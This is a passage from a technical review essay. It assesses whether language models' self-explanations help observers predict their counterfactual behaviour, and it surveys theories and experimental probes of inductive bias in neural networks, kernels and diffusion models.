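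The average difference was much smaller. Models' own explanations produced a higher NSG in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the Claude models, NSG was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with those of other models. Across the families, other models' explanations produced roughly 88% to 95% of the gain that models' own explanations did. Mayne and colleagues take the remainder as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But most of the gain must come from something another model can supply, such as general knowledge about which attributes matter for heart disease.

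Part of the improvement may come from correcting the observers' tendency to predict too many changes. When a model kept its original answer, observers without explanations wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the observer. With explanations, they did so in 12% to 20%. Mayne and colleagues consider this a benefit of explanations, and it does help anybody who wants correct predictions. However, an explanation could have this effect merely by arguing for the original answer, without identifying what would make the model change it.

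For the same reason, an NSG of 1 would establish only behavioural faithfulness on the counterfactuals tested, although Mayne and colleagues describe it as perfect faithfulness. The zebra explanation could get the same score even if the classifier responds to dry grass.

### The choice of counterfactuals

NSG for Qwen3-32B fell steadily as the researchers let counterfactuals differ from the original in more attributes, from one up to five. The main results therefore show how well explanations extend to very similar cases, but give little evidence about less familiar inputs, like the bank's self-employed applicants.

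More distant counterfactuals can also test something other than whether an observer understands the model's method. Mayne and colleagues discuss an example from earlier work, in which a model's explanation compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to conclude that the hummingbird is heavier. The counterfactual question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. An observer who fully understands the model's method will still fail to predict its answer without knowing the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

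Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared seven ways of making counterfactuals from yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Without explanations, human observers predicted the model's behaviour correctly 82% of the time when the alteration replaced a word like "all" with "some", but only 36% of the time when it reversed an assumption behind the question. Explanations lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points for one kind of alteration and raised it by as much as 6 for another, so a researcher could make the same explanations look useful or useless by choosing a different kind.

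Results from tables of patients and employees may not extend to open-ended conversation either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, with five observer models ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Explanations from two ordinary Qwen models didn't help any of the observers. The researchers then trained the models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped the weak observers but made the strong ones less accurate, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

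### The choice of observer

Scores depend on the observer even when the models and counterfactuals stay the same. In the study of 18 models, explanations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B as an observer from 65.0% to 76.9%, and that of Gemini 3 Flash from 79.4% to 84.2%. These correspond to NSGs of about 34% and 23%, so the difference between observers remains after dividing by the possible improvement. Hong and Roth found that explanations helped their weaker observer model about twice as much as their stronger one. The choice of observer affects rankings less than scores. Mayne and colleagues found that agreement between their five observers' rankings of the 18 models was 0.75, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

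What the observer already knows can have an even larger effect. In the main test, observers saw the model's original answer with or without an explanation, and the smallest Qwen model had the lowest NSG of all 18 models. In an additional test, observers without an explanation saw only the counterfactual question, and the same model had the highest NSG in its family. Mayne and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the model, unusually, gave almost the same answer throughout each dataset. Observers couldn't guess this from the counterfactual question alone, so seeing the original answer along with the explanation helped them a lot.

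If that description is right, the model's generalisation pattern is very easy to explain, because an observer told that "it nearly always gives the same answer" could predict its answers almost perfectly. Yet observers were right only 66% of the time when given the original answer, and 70% when also given the explanation. These low scores show that the model's explanations were poor and that the observers missed an obvious pattern, but they don't show that the pattern was complicated. A comparison based on models' own explanations can therefore rank a simple system below a more complicated one that describes itself better.

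Systems can also be compared without using their own explanations. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a single belief, inferred from some of a model's responses, predicts its other responses. For instance, the researchers use a model's decisions to predict the probabilities it states. Less capable models scored much lower. This test comes closer to measuring whether a short description fits a model's behaviour, but only for the kind of description the researchers chose.

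### People as observers

Tests with people have generally found smaller benefits. Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had studied some computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions from them about two kinds of classifier. One kind labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The students took both the counterfactual test and a forward test, in which they studied 16 examples and then predicted the model's outputs on new ones.

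The study compared five types of explanation. LIME estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. Anchor gives a condition under which the output will almost certainly stay the same. A third method shows edits that would change the output, a fourth shows a similar known case, and the fifth combines the other four. LIME improved accuracy on the census records by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 20). The method based on similar cases improved accuracy on counterfactual tests by about 10 points (interval roughly 1 to 18). None of the other results was statistically significant. The main analysis made twenty overlapping comparisons, and about one would be expected to be significant by chance alone, so even the two positive findings are weak evidence.

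An explanation can be correct but useless, as one film review shows. The model rated "a bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was that the review contained the word "bittersweet". In the counterfactual version, "bittersweet" was changed to "teary", along with some other words, and the model rated the review as negative. Anchor's condition no longer applied, so it did not help the students predict the new output. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions for this review were correct after the students had seen explanations.

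The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions. The combined explanations received some of the best ratings but didn't clearly improve accuracy. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about asking people to judge faithfulness.

Hong and Roth found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy when 28 participants predicted the answers of GPT-4, a 2023 model. With explanations, participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. The paper's abstract describes the improvement as consistent, but accuracy didn't improve for two of the seven kinds of question, and Hong and Roth acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect small effects reliably. Explanations helped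 most when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. In other cases, a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

Hong and Roth's results are also a reason not to treat language models as substitutes for human observers. On questions with two possible answers, their observer model matched the human participants' predictions only about 60% of the time. People may therefore gain much less from the explanations Mayne and colleagues tested than the language models did.

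### What people expect from a language model

Even without a report, people form expectations about a model from the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this process the human generalisation function. In the paper's survey, each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

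The participants didn't revise their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, but their revisions were fairly predictable. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict from the text which pairs would change people's estimates. Given one pair that had changed them and one that hadn't, it gave the first a higher probability 81% of the time. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a correct one.

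These expectations can make a more capable model worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose users correctly judge that the first model can only do arithmetic, but assume the second can do all three. They will ask the first model only arithmetic questions, and it will get none wrong. If they ask the second model equal numbers of each kind of question, it will get a third wrong.

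To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored eight of them by how well people's expectations matched their performance. The score for a single question was

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the person's estimated probability of a correct answer, and *α* is the importance of recognising the model's errors. A user with *α* = 1 relies on the model when *b* is at least 50%, and a user with *α* = 99 requires 99%. After the researchers rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1, GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold, with 0.569, and the worst at the 99% threshold, with 0.379. The reversal is less dramatic than it sounds, because all eight scores at the higher threshold were between 0.379 and 0.392. The values of *b* also came from BERT's predictions and not directly from people, and the models are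 now old.

Other studies suggest that people rely too much on what they know about other people when they predict what an AI will do. In a laboratory experiment, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people predicted other people's choices substantially more accurately than an AI's. It also discusses work by Dreyfuss and Raux, whose participants wrongly assumed that what is difficult for humans is difficult for a language model. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports a similar pattern in controlled simulations, where beliefs about an AI formed on one task carried over to unrelated tasks. If people generalise this way, they will find a system with uniformly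 good or bad abilities easier to predict than an equally accurate system with uneven abilities, even if neither gives any explanation.

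## Can a learner's inductive bias be written down as a formula?

The inductive bias of some simple learners can be written as an exact formula. Suppose a model predicts *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, where *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are the input features and *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> are weights. It has one training case, with features (2, 1) and target 5. Any weights with 2*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> = 5 fit this case perfectly, including (2.5, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 5). For the new input (0, 1), these three pairs of weights predict 0, 1 and 5.

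Gradient descent, the usual training method, will end at (2, 1) if both weights start at zero. With one training case, every change it makes is a multiple of that case's features, so the weights can only move along the line (2*c*, *c*), and they fit the target when *c* = 1. Of all the pairs that fit, (2, 1) also has the smallest sum of squares, which is 5, compared with 6.25 for (2.5, 0) and 25 for (0, 5). This preference is called minimum-norm bias, and linear models trained this way have it with any number of features and training cases. It depends on the starting weights. From (1, −2), gradient descent would end at (3, −1) and predict −1 for the new input.

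If the second feature is a volume in gallons, recording it in quarts instead multiplies it by 4. The training case becomes (2, 4) and the new input becomes (0, 4). Gradient descent from zero now chooses the weights (0.5, 1) and predicts 4 for the new input instead of 1. Part of the bias therefore lies in how people represent the data. The learner prefers small weights in both cases, but nobody can derive a prediction from that preference without knowing the units, much as nobody could say which of Goodman's hypotheses was simpler without choosing a vocabulary.

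For this learner, the formula is enough to answer all three questions people may have about generalisation. It explains the prediction of 1, gives the model's output for every other input (2*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>), and shows what the learner would do with different data.

### Kernel regression

Kernel regression extends this kind of formula to curved functions. A kernel *K*(*x*, *x*′) is a measure of the similarity between two inputs. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, give the standard formula for the prediction:

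*f̂*(*x*) = **k**(*x*) (**K** + *δ***I**)<sup>−1</sup> **y**

Here **y** lists the training targets, **k**(*x*) lists the similarity of the new input to each training input, and **K** is a table of the similarities between the training inputs. **I** is the identity matrix, and *δ* is a number that controls how closely the learner has to fit the data. With one training case and *δ* = 0, the prediction is the target multiplied by *K*(*x*, *x*<sub>1</sub>)/*K*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>). The two-feature model has the kernel *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub>′ + *x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>′, where the subscripts number the features, so its prediction is 5 × 1/5 = 1 in gallons and 5 × 16/20 = 4 in quarts.

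This formula gives each prediction but doesn't make it obvious which functions the learner can learn easily. To find out, researchers break the target function into components called eigenfunctions. A function *φ* is an eigenfunction of the kernel if averaging *K*(*x*, *x*′)*φ*(*x*′) over inputs *x*′ from the data distribution gives *φ*(*x*) multiplied by a constant *λ*, its eigenvalue. For instance, when the inputs are points spaced evenly around a circle, the eigenfunctions are waves with different numbers of cycles.

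Simon and colleagues define the learnability of an eigenfunction as the fraction of it that appears, on average, in the learner's prediction. They estimate it as

*L*<sub>i</sub> = *λ*<sub>i</sub> / (*λ*<sub>i</sub> + *κ*),

where *κ* is the same for all the eigenfunctions and falls as the number of training cases rises. If *δ* = 0, *κ* takes whatever value makes the learnabilities add up to the number of training cases. Suppose a kernel has only four eigenfunctions, with eigenvalues of 81, 9, 9 and 1. The formula then gives:

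| Training cases | *κ* | Eigenvalue 81 | Eigenvalue 9 (each of two) | Eigenvalue 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.36 |

Components with high eigenvalues take fewer examples to learn. The learnabilities in each row add up to the number of training cases whatever the kernel, so a kernel that makes one function easier to learn has to make others harder. This is a stronger form of Wolpert's no-free-lunch result because it holds for an average over these four functions rather than over every possible function. Simon and colleagues proved that the rule about totals is exact. The formula for individual learnabilities relies on an approximation they tested experimentally.

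A few training cases can be worse than none. If the target consists only of the component with eigenvalue 1, the equations give an expected squared error of 1 with no training cases, about 1.8 with one, and about 2.4 with two. The error rises because the learner fits the cases with other components, which it learns more easily.

The order in which a kernel learns functions may have little to do with how simple they seem to people. One example is parity, which is whether an odd number of the inputs are 1. Simon and colleagues show that any kernel unaffected by rotating the inputs needs exponentially more examples to learn parity as the number of inputs grows. With 21 inputs and 100,000 training cases, their bound puts the squared error above 0.81, while always predicting 0 would give an error of 1. The thirty recurrent networks discussed earlier learned to track parity perfectly, so the difficulty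 depends on the type of learner.

The equations for average error have a practical limitation, which is that they require full knowledge of the target function. Someone with that knowledge would have no need for the learner. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, reduce the requirement. They approximate each eigenfunction as a product of polynomials, one for each direction in which the data vary, and give a formula for its eigenvalue:

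*λ* = *c* × *γ*<sub>1</sub><sup>*a*₁</sup> × *γ*<sub>2</sub><sup>*a*₂</sup> × …

Here *γ*<sub>i</sub> is the variance of the data in direction *i*, *a*<sub>i</sub> is the degree of the polynomial in that direction, and *c* depends on the kernel and the total degree. The learner therefore picks up low-degree patterns in high-variance directions first. This also explains the effect of switching to quarts, which multiplies the second feature by 4 and its variance by 16. If the two features are uncorrelated, the eigenvalue of the second feature's straight-line component rises 16-fold relative to that of the first.

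Karkada and colleagues proved the approximation for data with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in two limiting cases. They then used it to predict how error falls with more training data on three collections of images, after estimating the target function from the images' labels. These predictions are for the learner's error averaged over possible training sets, so they don't identify which images a particular trained model will get wrong.

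### When neural networks behave like kernels

A neural network's output is not a weighted sum of fixed features, so the kernel formula doesn't apply to it directly. But if training changes the weights only slightly, a straight-line approximation around the starting weights *w*<sub>0</sub> is accurate:

*f*<sub>w</sub>(*x*) ≈ *f*<sub>w₀</sub>(*x*) + *g*(*x*) · (*w* − *w*<sub>0</sub>)

The list *g*(*x*) records how much a small change in each weight would alter the output for *x*. The network then acts approximately as a linear model with *g*(*x*) as its features, and gradient descent finds the smallest change in the weights that fits the data. The corresponding kernel, *g*(*x*) · *g*(*x*′), is called the neural tangent kernel. In wider networks, which have more units per layer, individual weights have to change less to fit the data. With suitable scaling, the linear approximation becomes exact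 in the limit of infinite width.

Real networks can come close to this limit on small tasks. Simon and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 500 units, and the learnability of each component closely matched the theory. In one experiment, the match was good even with layers as narrow as 20 units.

The kernel account fails when a network changes its features during training, which researchers call feature learning. The final kernel then depends on the data, so predictions calculated from the starting weights may be wrong. Ortiz Jimenez (2023), in *The inductive bias of deep learning*, found that the tangent kernel can indicate which of several tasks a network will find harder even when it can't predict how well the network will do on any of them. It worked best when the weights stayed near their starting values. Karkada and colleagues likewise found that networks that did learn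 features still learned the components of image data in the order that the kernel theory predicts. The theory therefore seems more reliable for predicting what is easier to learn than for predicting exactly how well a network will learn it.

### The simplicity account

Another theory starts with untrained networks. When a network's weights are drawn at random many times, *P*(*f*) is the fraction of draws for which the network computes the function *f*. If training consisted of drawing random weights until the network fitted the data, the chance of ending with each function that fits would be proportional to *P*(*f*). Gradient descent works differently, but earlier experiments provide evidence that it ends with roughly similar probabilities.

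The theory's main claim is that *P*(*f*) falls exponentially with the complexity of the function:

*P*(*f*) ≲ 2<sup>−*aK*(*f*) + *b*</sup>

*K*(*f*) is a measure of complexity, and *a* and *b* are constants. The value of *a* matters because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2<sup>*K*</sup>, so there are about a million times as many functions of complexity 30 as of complexity 10. If the bound is tight and *a* = 1, each function of complexity 30 is about a million times less likely than each function of complexity 10, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of either complexity. If *a* = 0.5 instead, each is only about a thousand times less likely, so the network is about a thousand times more likely to compute a function of complexity 30 than one of complexity 10.

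In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this on functions with seven yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2<sup>128</sup> such functions, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. They wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and measured its complexity by how well a standard compression method could shorten the string. They sampled 100 million sets of random weights for networks with ten layers. They could weaken the bias towards simple functions by drawing the weights from a wider range, without changing the network's design.

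They then trained networks of both kinds on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weakened bias did much worse than the others when the true function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complex. A learner that chose at random among all the functions that fitted the training data did no better than chance. Even in the networks with the weakened bias, the simplest functions were about 10<sup>25</sup> times as likely as the average function, but this preference for simplicity wasn't enough to offset the number of complex functions.

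Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the learned functions would be. They multiplied two terms:

*P*(*K* | *S*) ∝ *P*(*K*) × (1 − *ε*(*K*))<sup>*m*</sup>

The first term, *P*(*K*), is the probability that a random network has complexity *K*. The second is the probability that a function with error rate *ε* makes no mistakes on *m* training cases, averaged over the most accurate functions of that complexity. For example, a function that is wrong on 5% of inputs has roughly a 4% chance of fitting 64 training cases. The first term depends only on the network, and the second only on the data. Their product reproduced the main features of trained networks' results across three target functions and several training set sizes.

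This is good evidence that the bias matters, because the researchers changed it and the results changed as predicted. They found similar patterns with handwritten digits and with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, but couldn't calculate the second term for problems of that size. The account describes the learner, but it explains little about any one trained model. A thousand networks trained on the same 64 inputs, starting from different random weights, ended with many different functions. The formula predicts how complex these functions are likely to be, but not which one a given network will compute.

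### Simple in which language?

Any measure of complexity depends on a language for describing functions. When complexity is measured by the length of a computer program, the choice of language can change the result only by a limited amount, because one can always add a program that translates from one language to the other. But the translator could easily be longer than 128 bits, which is enough to write out any function in this experiment in full, so this limit is of little help here. Mingard and colleagues respond that other measures of complexity give similar results.

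A more satisfying response is to choose the language to match the network. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer network with restricted weights that corresponds exactly to a type of logical formula. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) describes the same model in detail. Each first-layer unit checks one combination of conditions, such as "bright and odourless", and the second layer outputs 1 if any check succeeds. The network can also reverse its final answer. A function's complexity is the number of conditions in its shortest formula, which equals the smallest number of non-zero first-layer weights needed to represent it.

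In this language, the rule "bright and odourless" for the oatmeal bowls has a complexity of 2. "At least two good qualities" has a complexity of 6, because the formula has to list three pairs of qualities. Of the eight rules that fit the five labelled bowls, "bright and odourless" is the shortest, so a learner that always chose the shortest formula would choose it and use it to classify all the other bowls. Mingard's experiments used seven inputs. With a penalty on non-zero weights, a network trained to compute the parity of four of the inputs learned exactly the shortest formula, which has eight combinations, and got every test case right. Training used random search because gradient descent doesn't work directly with such restricted weights.

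The same preference can make a learner less accurate on unseen cases as it gets more data. Suppose the true rule is the parity of four inputs, and the training set contains the four cases in which the first two inputs are 0. The shortest formula that fits is the parity of the last two inputs, which is right for 4 of the other 12 cases. If the training set grows to all eight cases in which the first input is 0, the shortest formula becomes the parity of the last three inputs, which is wrong for every remaining case.

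Mingard also shows how far two measures of complexity, compressibility and formula length, can diverge. Repeating the pattern 0100 gives a string that depends only on the last two inputs, so its formula needs two conditions however many inputs there are. Repeating 01001 gives a string that compresses about as well, but its formula keeps growing as inputs are added, because a pattern of length five doesn't depend on only a few inputs. The gap is even clearer for parity, which a person can describe in one sentence, but whose shortest formula with seven inputs contains 448 conditions, the most any function can require. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) uses a third measure, under which the simplest functions give nearly all input combinations the same label. By that measure, "the first input is 1" is as complex as parity, since each labels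 half the combinations 1.

The claim that networks prefer simple functions is therefore incomplete in the same way as the claim that the learner prefers small weights. It becomes a prediction only with a particular measure of complexity, and so far researchers have derived the right measure from the network's design only in very small models. Even in those models, complexity doesn't fully determine how common a function is, since Mingard found that parity functions were much rarer among random networks than other functions with formulas of the same length.

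### A formula for new images

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) gives a formula that predicts the individual images these models produce. Diffusion models generate images by starting with random noise and gradually removing it, which they learn to do by training on images with noise added. For a finite training set, the best possible solution to this task is known exactly. At each step, it estimates how likely the noisy image is to have come from each training image, and moves the noisy image towards each one in proportion to that likelihood. As the noisy image gets closer to one training image, that image becomes the likeliest origin and its pull grows stronger, so the result is always a copy of a training image.

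Real diffusion models produce new images, so they must fall short of this solution in some useful way. Kamb and Ganguli attribute it to two properties of convolutional networks, which process an image by applying the same small filters everywhere. The first is locality, which means that the change to each pixel depends only on the pixels near it. The second is equivariance, which means that the network treats a patch in the same way wherever it appears. The best solution that has both properties changes the value *φ*(*x*) of the pixel at position *x* according to

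*M*(*x*) = Σ<sub>p</sub> *W*(*p*) × (√*ᾱ* *p*<sub>0</sub> − *φ*(*x*)) / (1 − *ᾱ*)

The sum covers every patch *p* in every training image, and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the patch's central pixel. *W*(*p*) is the probability that the area around *x* came from *p*, and *ᾱ* rises towards 1 as the noise disappears. Different parts of the image can now move towards patches from different training images. The result is a mosaic in which each pixel matches the centre of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings.

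Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has two training images, one completely black and the other completely white. With patches of three by three pixels, the formula can produce an enormous number of new images from these two, because it allows any black-and-white image in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch centred on it. A black stripe two pixels wide is allowed because six of the nine pixels in the patch around each of its pixels are black, but a stripe one pixel wide isn't, because only three are.

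To test the theory, the researchers gave the formula and a trained network the same initial noise and compared the resulting images. They measured agreement with *r*², which is 1 for a perfect match. They used two types of convolutional network, ResNets and UNets:

| Training images | Median *r*², ResNet | Median *r*², UNet |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
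| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 0.95, for the best model on CIFAR-10. The formula also reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last stages of generation, each pixel depends on an area less than about five pixels across, so one part of the image becomes a leg without any information about the number of legs elsewhere.

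Two choices in the test relied on the trained networks. Kamb and Ganguli chose the patch size at each stage by measuring the distance over which pixels influenced one another in each trained network. For UNets trained on faces, they also found that a version of the formula without equivariance fitted better, possibly because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every picture. The formula is therefore more reliable for explaining a trained network than for predicting what a network will do before it is trained.

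It is also unclear how much of the locality comes from the networks' design. A UNet can in principle use information from the whole image, yet it relied on small areas late in the process, which suggests that the training images have some influence. *Locality in image diffusion models emerges from data statistics*, a paper cited in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026), attributes locality to the data, judging by its title.

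Within these limits, the formula covers all three targets of explanation. It predicts the image a network will make from particular noise, it does so for any noise, and it can be recalculated with a different training set to see what would change. However, although it describes the learner briefly, it is a very long description of the trained model. For 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, each change to each pixel involves a sum over about 51 million patches. The evidence also bears mainly on behavioural rather than mechanistic faithfulness.

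Many diffusion models also have attention layers, which violate the assumption of locality by letting distant parts of an image influence each other directly. For one such model trained on CIFAR-10, the formula's median *r*² over 100 images was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the solution that only copies training images, so the formula still partly predicted the model's new images. In the largest group of cases, the attention model appeared to turn part of the formula's patchwork into a recognisable object, and Kamb and Ganguli have no formula for that step.

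## Can inductive bias be measured by giving a model ambiguous data?

When researchers can't derive a learner's inductive bias from its design, they can look for it by experiment. They train the learner on data that several rules fit, then check which rule its answers follow on new inputs. The five labelled oatmeal bowls are ambiguous in this way. If a learner labels the bowl with all three good qualities "not tasty" and the other two untried bowls "tasty", it has followed the rule "exactly two good qualities". This result applies to only one trained model, so researchers need to repeat the experiment with many datasets to describe the learner.

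### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned this design into a general test they call an inductive bias probe. They wanted to know whether a network trained to predict sequences, such as the moves of a game, also learns the process behind those sequences, such as the changing position on the board.

The probe starts from a hypothesis about which facts about an input matter. These facts are the input's state, and a function *φ* gives the state *φ*(*x*) of each input *x*. For a game, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. The test then has four steps:

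1. Researchers give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and label a small sample of inputs according to their states.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the network on this sample.
3. They record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
4. They repeat this with new random labels and compare the predictions across all the copies.

The labels are arbitrary, so the test doesn't count correct answers. It checks whether inputs with the same state get the same answer, and whether inputs with different states can get different ones. If *m*<sub>D</sub> is the network after fine-tuning on dataset *D*, the two scores are

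R-IB = P[*m*<sub>D</sub>(*x*) = *m*<sub>D</sub>(*x*′) | *φ*(*x*) = *φ*(*x*′)]

D-IB = 1 − P[*m*<sub>D</sub>(*x*) = *m*<sub>D</sub>(*x*′) | *φ*(*x*) ≠ *φ*(*x*′)]

R-IB measures how far the learner respects states, and D-IB how far it distinguishes them.

One of the domains in the paper is a line of numbered positions. An agent starts at position 1, and each move is "left", "right" or "stay". The state is the agent's position. Suppose the sample contains only "stay, right", which ends at position 2, and "right, right, stay", which ends at position 3. Whatever labels these two sequences get, a rule based on the position fits them, and so does a rule based on the last move. Four new sequences separate the rules: "right" and "right, stay" end at position 2, while "right, right" and "right, stay, right, stay" end at position 3. Averaged over the four possible labellings of the sample and all pairs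 of different new sequences, the scores are:

| Learner | R-IB | D-IB | R-IB, rescaled | D-IB, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by position | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Goes by last move | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always answers 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Even the learner that goes by position has a D-IB of only 0.5, because random labelling gives both positions the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that 1 is the best value, which here means doubling D-IB and replacing R-IB with 2 × R-IB − 1. Neither score is informative alone, because a constant predictor gets a perfect R-IB and a random guesser gets a perfect rescaled D-IB.

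Some states, such as the speed of a planet, vary continuously, so pairs of inputs don't divide neatly into "same" and "different". For these, the probe uses an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state of every input. For each pair of inputs, the researchers calculate

*Î*(*x*, *x*′) = −min<sub>h</sub> E<sub>D</sub>[*ℓ*(*h*(*m*<sub>D</sub>(*x*)), *m*<sub>D</sub>(*x*′))],

where *ℓ* measures error and *h* is any permitted way of converting one prediction into the other. A high value means that the prediction for one input is a good guide to the prediction for the other. They calculate the same quantity for the oracle. If the network extrapolates as the oracle does, the two values match, and a graph of one against the other follows a 45-degree line.

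### Planets without gravity

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. The researchers fine-tuned the network separately on 100 datasets, each with 100 examples whose outputs were a linear function of this state. The results were far from the 45-degree line. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

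They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as *F* = *Gm*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*². To see what law the predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)). Three of the formulas don't contain the distance *r*. When they applied the same search to the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law every time.

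The paper concludes that the network extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same test set and the same fine-tuned network, which computes one function. A more cautious reading is that no short formula fits that function well, so the search returned whatever formula happened to fit each sample.

The comparison with the oracle is also uneven because the oracle received the masses directly, while the network received only positions. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could hardly infer it. The researchers partly compensated by including two labelled observations from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the work with pairs of bodies whose masses were closer together, so that both masses affected the recorded motion. The network still did badly on the probe, and the search returned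 *F* ∝ *m*<sub>1</sub>/*e*<sup>r</sup>. Missing information about mass is therefore unlikely to fully explain the network's poor results.

### Othello and the line of positions

Vafa and colleagues tested five types of network, and on a line with five positions, all of them learned to predict only legal moves. The transformer had the lowest scores on the probe, with an R-IB of 0.48 and a D-IB of 0.68. The LSTM, an older design, scored highest, at 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were higher on lines with fewer positions.

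The networks also learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, and their top prediction for the next move was legal at least 99% of the time. The probe compared these networks with untrained ones, which started fine-tuning from random weights. The last column below comes from a separate test, in which the researchers fine-tuned the networks to say which colour had more pieces on the board:

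| Network | Earlier training | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy on majority colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | none | 0.23 | 0.99 | 75.5% |
| Recurrent network | Othello moves | 0.63 | 0.80 | 79.2% |
| Transformer | none | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% |
| Transformer | Othello moves | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% |
| Mamba-2 (a newer design) | none | 0.47 | 0.90 | 82.1% |
| Mamba-2 (a newer design) | Othello moves | 0.65 | 0.69 | 97.0% |

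Learning Othello moves lowered D-IB in all five types of network. Vafa and colleagues suggest this is because two different boards can allow exactly the same legal moves, and a network that only has to predict legal moves doesn't need to distinguish them. Among pairs of different boards, the trained transformer's D-IB was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed, so it tended to group boards by their legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the whole board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the legal moves right.

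The table also casts doubt on the paper's claim that networks with better scores learn new tasks about the board better. The paper combines the scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and supports the claim with correlations of 0.46 to 0.97, given without their signs. Recalculating the correlations between this ratio and accuracy from the published figures for all ten networks gives about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 on the three tasks. These closely match the published sizes but are negative, so a higher ratio went with worse performance on these tasks in these experiments. For example, training the transformer on Othello moves reduced its ratio from 4.5 to 1.9 but greatly improved its accuracy on the majority colour.

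Scores also vary with the number of fine-tuning examples. With 10 examples per dataset, the trained transformer's R-IB on Othello was 0.86 and its D-IB was 0.36, a little like the scores of a constant predictor. With 500 examples, its R-IB was 0.58 and its D-IB was 0.85. The scores are therefore useful to someone who plans to fine-tune the network in the same way, but they don't isolate what the network had learned before fine-tuning.

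### Was the orbit network given a fair chance?

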